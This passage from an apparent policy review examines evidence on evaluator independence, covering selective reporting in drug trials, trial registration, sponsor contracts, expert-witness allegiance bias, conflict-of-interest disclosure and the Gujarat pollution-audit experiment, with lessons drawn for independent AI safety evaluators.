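| – in a journal as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – in no journal | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Honest reporting of unsuccessful trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials in the 2022 paper; the original count was 3 of 36.) The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. That inflation disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those tend to be the doses that did well in trials, so this check leaves out much of what companies might have wanted to hide.

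The remaining selective reporting involved two of the four drugs. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, and the sixth tested desvenlafaxine. Two more desvenlafaxine trials, both unsuccessful, appeared only in a joint article that used a different method for handling dropouts than planned and reported a significant result. Trials of the two drugs that the FDA approved in 2013 were not selectively reported.

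The public US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would accept only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

None of the six unpublished trials listed in the 2022 paper has a registry number, while all 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form. That fits the idea that public registration makes it hard to keep a trial unpublished, but five of the six tested the same drug, so a few decisions about one product could have produced the pattern. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of it anyway.

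### Large heart trials before and after registration

A widely cited test of preregistration in heart research is Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded the trials, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Trials this large nearly always get published, so missing studies are unlikely to explain the results.

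Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

These trials were publicly funded, so they are better evidence about selective reporting than about sponsorship. Academic researchers have their own reasons to want a positive result. Although industry contributed money or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, nearly all of those still failed to show a benefit.

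Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence for the role of registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in almost half of the trials, which is close to the earlier rate. In seven of the 30 earlier papers, the researchers hadn't identified a primary outcome.

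Choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results makes a false positive much more likely. Suppose researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes in real trials are usually related, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%.

Registration began for every trial at once, so the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one other explanation, that later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They can't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The Institute was also more directly involved in running the later trials.

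The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Many early trials measured blood pressure, artery width or similar outcomes, which are easier to improve than survival. But the drop remains among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about 7 of 14 such trials showed a benefit before 2000, and 1 of 21 afterwards. Registration probably contributed to the decline, but the study can't show how much, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim.

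Preregistration doesn't always have this effect. *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies, found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects among preregistered studies, though they had larger samples. Registered Reports, however, where a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before the study begins, tend to contain fewer positive findings, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. One explanation is that a Registered Report removes the author's reward for a positive result, while ordinary preregistration only makes it easier to see what the author did to get one. Researchers who choose either format may also differ from those who don't. More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

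### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration can prevent selective reporting only if researchers follow their registered plans or someone notices when they don't, and often neither happens. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, collected studies that had checked published trials against their registry entries. In the median study, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. In this practice, called outcome switching, researchers may drop the registered outcome, make it secondary, promote another in its place or change when it is measured.

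Later studies give similar or worse figures. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports changed primary outcomes in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, most often a change in the time of measurement. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports changes in 49% of 212 COVID-19 trials, and only 16 of the 104 altered trials came with an explanation. Some of those changes were probably sensible, since doctors were still learning about the disease, but readers can't tell which ones without an explanation.

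Switching a trial's outcome doesn't always make its results look better. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found 23 switches among 101 trials, none of them mentioned in the articles. The reviewers could determine the effect of 16 switches, and 6 of those favoured a significant result. On average, though, switching seems to go with better-looking results. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, trials with altered outcomes reported larger effects than other trials, even after adjustment for funding source and other possible biases, which suggests that the practice isn't confined to companies.

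Many researchers also register late or never. They registered 49 of the 101 colorectal trials only retrospectively, which gave them a chance to register outcomes that had already shown favorable results. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25% in 2005, when the journal editors' rule took effect, to 52% in 2015.

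Registration also does not guarantee that results will appear, as Oostrom found with antidepressants. The 2007 law allows the US government to fine those who fail to post results, but Turner and colleagues noted that it had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study. Registration has made selective reporting much easier to detect, but journals still publish papers with switched outcomes, and regulators rarely penalize failures to report results.

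### JAMA's rule on independent analysis

From July 2005, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) tried a stricter safeguard, requiring a statistician at an academic institution to analyse the raw data of any industry-sponsored trial it published. No other major journal adopted this rule. JAMA introduced it after a series of scandals in which drug makers had hidden or manipulated unfavourable data, according to *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013).

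Rumours soon spread that drug companies would boycott JAMA. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in JAMA and two rival journals for three years before and after the rule. An industry trial here means any trial with commercial funding or free supplies.

| Journal | Industry trials, 2002–2005 | Industry trials, 2005–2008 |
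|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

JAMA published 44 fewer industry trials, while its two rival journals published 64 more. The number of other trials in JAMA went from 71 to 70. This is what one would expect if companies had sent their trials elsewhere, which Wager and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation.

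The breakdown by type of funding fits this explanation less well. In JAMA, trials that a company paid for entirely fell only from 49 to 39, while jointly funded trials fell from 23 to 5 and those given only free drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19. Academic statisticians usually analyse the last two kinds anyway, so the rule should hardly have affected them. JAMA told the team that acceptance rates by funding source weren't available, so the team couldn't tell whether companies had submitted fewer trials or the journal had accepted fewer. JAMA's editors may have become more selective, or editors at the other journals may have become more interested in industry trials.

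The evidence on whether the rule made published results less biased is poor. Wager and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the trials. According to the systematic review *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, JAMA dropped the rule in 2013 after finding that it made no significant difference to study results. But a company that expects an outsider to check its analysis has good reason to get it right first, so the checkers would find little to change even if the rule worked as a deterrent. JAMA's finding also can't cover trials whose sponsors avoided the journal, which may have needed checking most.

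Rothman and Evans (2006), in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, also questioned the choice of academic statisticians, arguing that academics have their own biases and usually escape the intense scrutiny that regulators give to company analyses. The antidepressant research partly supports this argument, because the FDA had accurate results for the same trials that journals misreported. But it also shows that a regulator's scrutiny of the data doesn't control what journals later publish.

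Independent analysis was rare in the journals that gained trials. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, obtained the protocols of 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had analysed the data independently in two of them, and the company had paid those authors both times. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that company analysts took part in 47% of 600 trials and did the whole analysis in 21%.

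Without a common rule, the phrase "independent statistical analysis" has lost much of its meaning. In *What Constitutes an Independent Statistical Analysis?*, Abraham, Ahn and colleagues (2018) found that phrase or a similar one in 17 of 190 drug trials from 2013, but only seven of the 17 met JAMA's old definition. In some of the others, the statistician had only checked the sponsor's analysis or offered assistance. Of those 17 trials, 59% were positive, against 71% of the rest, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance.

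The registration rule had a better chance of working than JAMA's rule because many leading journals adopted it together. A company that disliked it couldn't take its trial to an equally prestigious journal without one. AI evaluators who insist on strict terms may have the same problem as JAMA if developers can hire less demanding evaluators.

### Contracts that give the sponsor control

A trial's contract may settle who can publish the results long before they reach a journal. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials from 1994–95 for *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a paper that first appeared in JAMA. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints, such as a right to review the text.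 In 16 trials the sponsor could see data as they accumulated, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned any of these terms.

In 2001, Davidoff, DeAngelis and other editors of leading journals called for contracts that gave researchers access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis and the right to publish (*Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*). The contracts hardly changed. Publication constraints appeared in 40 of the 44 Danish protocols from 1994–95 (91%) and in 41 of 44 from 2004 (93%). *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) found them in 29 of 32 fully industry-sponsored trials that Danish committees approved in 2012–13 (91%). The sponsor could stop 23 of those 32 trials for any reason. The forms that patients signed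 never mentioned the limits on publication.

These constraints vary in strength. A company that may only comment on a draft has much less power than one that can forbid publication, but Kasenda and colleagues had to combine the two because the protocols were often too vague to separate them. In the 2012–13 sample of 42 trials, researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13, and the sponsor could delay publication in 21. Ten of the 42 trials had only partial industry sponsorship. None of these studies compared the results of trials with and without these clauses, so they show how often sponsors could have interfered, but not how often they did. The redaction rights in some AI evaluation contracts raise similar questions.

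The power to watch the data and stop early is easier to connect with bias. Suppose a sponsor checks the results of a trial of a useless drug five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this with stricter thresholds, but only if the sponsor fixes the number of checks and the stopping rule beforehand.

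Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which trials that stopped early for benefit overstated the effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that were not stopped early. Regulators approved Eli Lilly's drotrecogin alfa based on a trial that stopped early because the drug seemed to work. The company withdrew the drug in 2011 after a later trial found no significant benefit. Many sponsors could stop a trial early. In 40 of the 69 *Lancet* trials that Lundh and colleagues examined, the sponsor had access to the accumulating data, and in 24 of those 40 it could stop the trial with few or no restrictions.

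Readers can't rely on the published articles to reveal such arrangements. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 articles whose authors suggested that they had been free to publish as they wished, but the protocols of 18 of those trials gave the company a right to review or block the text. Lundh and colleagues looked at 12 industry-funded trials in *The Lancet* that appeared independent of the funder, and found signs of the funder's influence in the protocols of eight. Four of the articles stated that the sponsor had no part in the writing, but the protocols gave it one.

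*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, an international guideline for trial protocols, now recommends that researchers describe the sponsor's role in a trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting, including any authority over those activities. A protocol can follow this recommendation in full and still give the sponsor final authority over publication.

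## Forensic experts assigned at random to one side

Researchers can't assign drug companies to trials at random, so they struggle to separate a sponsor's influence from its choice of what to test and whom to hire. Psychologists have been able to use random assignment to study expert witnesses. In many US cases, the prosecution and the defence each pay an expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. They assigned each expert to a side at random and deceived them into believing that side had hired them.

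### The same case files for both sides

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers emailed practitioners around the country to offer free training in two common risk-assessment tools. In return, the practitioners would come back a few weeks later to score case files for an out-of-state justice system, at $100 a file. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. A retired lawyer met them for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave each group a pep talk to match.

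The experts believed the state was considering the offenders for civil commitment, which can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end. Every expert scored the same three real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed the consultation was fake.

Experts using one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), judge traits such as lack of remorse and give a total score between 0 and 40. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as an offender's age and past convictions, so it leaves less room for judgement. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The gap on the Static-99R was smaller.

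| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the sides, in standard deviations | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a random prosecution expert scores higher than a random defence expert | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
| Pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored much higher | 29% | 18% to 20% |

The gaps in the first row come from *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024), which describes the Static-99R differences as not statistically significant. The second row follows from the first if scores on each side form a bell curve with the same spread. The chance is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With no bias, the chance would be 50%.

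For the PCL-R, "much higher" in the last row means more than six points higher. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that ordinary variation should produce a gap that large in that direction in under 3% of pairs. Six points can matter a great deal because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 as the danger level.

Bias was therefore larger where experts had more discretion, though two tools are too few to prove a general rule. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator who counts how many hacking tasks a model completes should be less vulnerable to bias than one who decides whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. UVA Health noted that not every expert showed bias. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the gap between the two sides could have come from bias on one side or both.

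### Did each side just hire sympathetic experts?

The same team had already found a larger gap in real cases. According to Short, the prosecution's experts in 23 Texas trials gave PCL-R scores about one standard deviation higher than the defence's experts. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to help them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, therefore distinguish selection effects, where a lawyer picks an expert who already favours their side, from allegiance effects, where an expert starts to favour that side after being hired. Court records can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

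Assigning experts at random spreads harsh and lenient scorers about evenly between the sides before anyone meets the lawyer. Any gap in scores too large to be chance must therefore come from what happens after assignment. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't explain the differences either.

Selection probably matters in real cases too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Short reports that 9% would work only for the defence, and that those who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution. But subtracting the experimental gap from the Texas gap wouldn't give the size of the selection effect, because experts in real trials spend far longer with the lawyers and often gather different information,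 which could strengthen their allegiance.

It is also hard to tell which side's experts are more accurate. For *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 of the Texas offenders whom both sides had assessed. The raters agreed closely with each other (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly with the state's experts (0.29) and the defence's (0.14). Their scores were significantly higher than the experts' scores, rather than between the two sides', so averaging two partisan opinions may not give the right answer. However, the raters had only the files, while some of the experts had also interviewed the offender, so the raters' scores aren't a perfect benchmark.

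Murrie and colleagues assigned forensic experts to a side at random, and the experts still favoured the side they thought they were working for. Assigning AI evaluators at random therefore won't prevent them from favouring the developer if they still regard it as their client.

### Allegiance without intent

Most participants didn't seem to know they were shading their scores, though an expert could do so deliberately to please a client. When the researchers sent them the results, participants tended to think other kinds of experts were vulnerable to the bias. Public employees blamed private practitioners, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones.

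Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they want to. They first gave 139 professional auditors five invented accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an investor considering the company's shares. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, though no real client or fee was involved. If anything, the auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form told them that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

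The gap doesn't show which group was biased, because an investor might reasonably want a stricter auditor. The team's second experiment had a benchmark, an expert panel's $14 million valuation of a fictional company. The participants were 112 members of the public, mostly young adults, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about the company. The agents first advised their clients on its price, then privately estimated its value for the researchers, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the panel's figure. On average, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

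If the agents had been knowingly exaggerating for their clients, they should have stopped in order to earn the bonus. They didn't, which suggests that they believed their own figures. They knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people working for a client look for arguments in the client's favour, and that those arguments then come to mind most easily when they try to be neutral. People may also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already said in public. Both can happen without intent to mislead.

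The type of payment did not significantly affect agents' private estimates. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for further business from the client. A third experiment paid everyone the flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased than the rest, but chance could explain the difference. Each of these two experiments split 56 agents among six groups, so either could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were tiny compared with a contract that keeps an evaluation firm in business. The results suggest that a flat fee won't make an evaluator neutral, but they can't show that larger payments, or friendships between evaluators and developers' staff, are harmless.

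The agents also had to argue for a client before giving their neutral estimate, which nobody asks AI evaluators to do. The auditors are a closer match to AI evaluators, and their bias was modest.

### What disclosure does to the adviser

If experts can't correct their own bias, readers who know about the conflict of interest may be able to correct for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. Some rules for AI evaluators also include it.

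Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure of conflicts of interest with a game in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins. The guessers earned more for accuracy and took advice from someone who knew more about the jar. Advisers with a conflict earned more if the guess was too high. Disclosing the conflict made their advice more biased, and the guessers didn't discount it enough.

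Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. An adviser who hasn't disclosed a conflict of interest says $23, and the guesser takes off $1 and guesses $22. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser says $27. The guesser is now more suspicious and takes off $3, but guesses $24, which is twice as far from the truth.

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the other person, or they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In other studies, people who had heard a disclosure worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation, and they were less likely to comply if they could decline without the adviser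 seeing.

Later experiments have found that disclosure can help, as Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge. They describe three sets of conditions:

- Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback on its accuracy.
- Church and Kuang found the same when investors could punish advisers for bad advice.
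- Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms told advisers to put clients first.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unusually easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's game, bad advice always led to a penalty if the investor chose to pursue one, and Church and Kuang themselves wrote that real investors may be unable to tell bias from bad luck. The objection is sound, although Cain has an interest in defending the original result. Disclosure seems to work best when readers can check the advice later and penalize the adviser if it was wrong.

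Readers of an AI safety report can seldom check its conclusions against later events or show that a score was biased. A model that causes no disaster in its first year may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. An evaluator can defend a low score by pointing to reasonable choices about prompts and time limits. Reputation may not be much of a safeguard, because the evaluator's customer is often the developer rather than the public.

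The coin-jar result may overstate the danger of disclosure, because the advisers profited directly from a high guess and the game had no professional standards. An evaluator on a fixed fee has less reason to exaggerate after disclosing a conflict. These experiments are a good reason to add other safeguards while still disclosing conflicts.

### Reminders, neutral appointment and blinding

There is little evidence that telling experts to be objective reduces their bias. Short gave some participants a summary of an expert witness's duty to the court, and it didn't reduce their bias, though only 38 people took part. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested a more demanding method in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. Experts using this method list the evidence in a grid and mark whether each item fits each possible explanation, but it made no significant difference.

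Their experiment also provides some evidence on court appointment. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse after receiving a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ significantly between the three groups. But participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did. Those working for the court fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either side. They had received a more balanced letter, so the neutral briefing may have helped more than the neutral employer. The bias is hard to reproduce in this kind of study. Two earlier teams used the same case materials and letters as each other, but only one induced it.

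Some courts let opposing experts testify together, after writing a joint report on where they agree. In a simulation of this with clinicians and doctoral students, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) found that the prosecution's experts rated the defendant as far more responsible for the crime than the defence's experts did, whether they testified jointly or separately. However, the researchers had matched people to sides by their existing attitudes, so much of that gap may have been there from the start. A court or regulator that appoints a single expert would also get that person's existing attitudes, with no opposing expert to challenge them.

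Blinding keeps experts from knowing which side hired them, so they can't favour that side. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested it on 580 members of scientific societies, who estimated the probability that a theft suspect had used a certain stairwell. The correct answer was 50%. Blinding had no clear advantage before participants saw any other expert's answer. The blinded group was off by an average of 33.6 percentage points, compared with 32.6 for participants working for the defence and 34.8 for those working for the prosecution.

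This was a poor test of blinding, however. About 88% of those who answered without help got the probability wrong, so errors in reasoning probably hid any effect of allegiance. The researchers also counted answers of 20% and 80% as equally wrong, though one helps the defence and the other the prosecution. Participants made fewer errors when told that a panel of 12 scientists had agreed on 50%, but this effectively gave them the correct answer.

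Wong and colleagues also describe a study of chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits, in which radiologists working for the plaintiffs reported signs of exposure far more often than blinded radiologists did. The difference arose in real professional work, but the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen their radiologists, so it combines the effects of selection and allegiance.

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed that an independent body pass each case to a randomly chosen expert without revealing who is paying. Lawyers might accept this, because mock jurors in a malpractice case found blinded experts more credible and were more likely to side with the party that used one. But the proposal would let a party withhold an unfavourable opinion, so it could commission several blind reviews and show the court only the most favourable one. The same problem arises when unfavourable drug trials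 go unpublished. A public list of commissioned reviews would make this easier to detect.

Blinding an AI evaluator in this way would be difficult, since everyone knows that a developer wants its own model to pass. It would be more practical to blind the people who grade the model's answers. They could grade without knowing which company made the model, whether an answer came from the new model or an older one, or what score would trigger extra safeguards. This would protect the grading from allegiance, but the evaluator's other staff would still know who the client was when they chose the tasks and wrote the report.

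## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned forensic experts to a side, but the experts still thought that side was paying them. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, also changed who paid. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on the auditors of industrial plants. A second team measured the same pollution, so the researchers could check the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

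### Audits that cost less than the work

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

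The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board also punished polluters when it had evidence against them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and reportedly as little as 10,000 for some. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably making up some of their readings. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't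 following them up.

The auditors' readings looked suspicious. The law limited suspended particulate matter (fine dust and soot) from boiler chimneys to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit and that 73% fell in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it.

When the second team measured the same chimneys, it found only 19% of plants in that band just under the limit and 59% over the limit. This counts against innocent explanations for the pattern, such as plants spending only enough on filters to meet the limit, or officials setting the limit where most plants could just meet it. The second team also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample, even at a clean plant.

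### Four changes to the audit system

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new audit system, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. More audit firms volunteered than the study needed.
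2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. These visits are called back-checks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they never competed for the same work.
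4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. If an auditor reported 100 units, the back-check reading was 150 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.5. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors were paid 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Under the published formula, an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could get a good score because the errors would partly cancel.

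Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the ordinary system. Those plants' auditors had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay or reach the board. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare both systems against the same independent measurements.

### The fall in false reports

The table combines the results for eight measures of air and water pollution.

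| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the ordinary system, about 44 of every 100 readings should have shown a violation, and auditors reported about 29 of those (two-thirds) as compliant. Under the new system, they reported about one in seven such readings as compliant. The two shares assume that auditors rarely reported a violation where there was none. The figures for the new system follow from the paper's regression, which adjusts for region.

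Some false reporting continued. The gap disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 points remained for water pollutants. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

Auditors' readings also moved closer to the true levels. Under the ordinary system they were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system reduced that gap by about 0.21 standard deviations. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, one standard measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, so 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit of 30.

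About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the results to represent all the plants, the estimated reduction in false reports of compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

Some of the original gap may also have arisen even when auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were. They could run their filters for the day of the audit and switch them off afterwards. But plants under both systems could do this, so it doesn't explain why the gap shrank so much under the new system.

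### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. The economists' paper does not give that percentage, and the small difference it reports in air pollution could easily be due to chance.

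The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants polluted less, but most of them stayed above the limit. The average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

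The board's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters responded. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. Accurate AI evaluations would likewise do little to change developers' behaviour if nobody acted on bad results.

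### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination of all four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable results.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the fee is high but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants choose their auditors, they can still shop for a lenient one even when payment is central, and back-checks are weaker because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A randomly assigned auditor still can't do a proper audit if the fee doesn't cover its cost. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. Duflo and colleagues do cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in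 which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

The higher fee probably did not work simply as a reward. The researchers estimated that an auditor who had been inventing readings would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant to take real ones. The fee was only 21,000 rupees above the average market price, so the average auditor earned slightly less by switching to honest work.

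Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Extra income doesn't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the money on better work for all its clients. On the stricter test, which compares auditors' readings with back-checks, the difference within firms was 0.15 standard deviations. This is close to the overall result, but the sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

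The accuracy bonus seems to have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution had been falling through the first year at plants under the new system. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. But every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main experiment. The researchers had also just applied the bonus formula to the first year's readings to show auditors how it worked, so auditors may have responded partly to learning how inaccurate they had been. The team also reassigned auditors to plants each year, which could have contributed to the jump.

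There is tentative evidence that back-checks alone can make auditors more accurate, even when the plant chooses and pays them. Late in the study, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, probably because they realised that the colleges might check any of their work. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by the same economists, found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, which suggests that not every plant wanted the cheapest favourable report.

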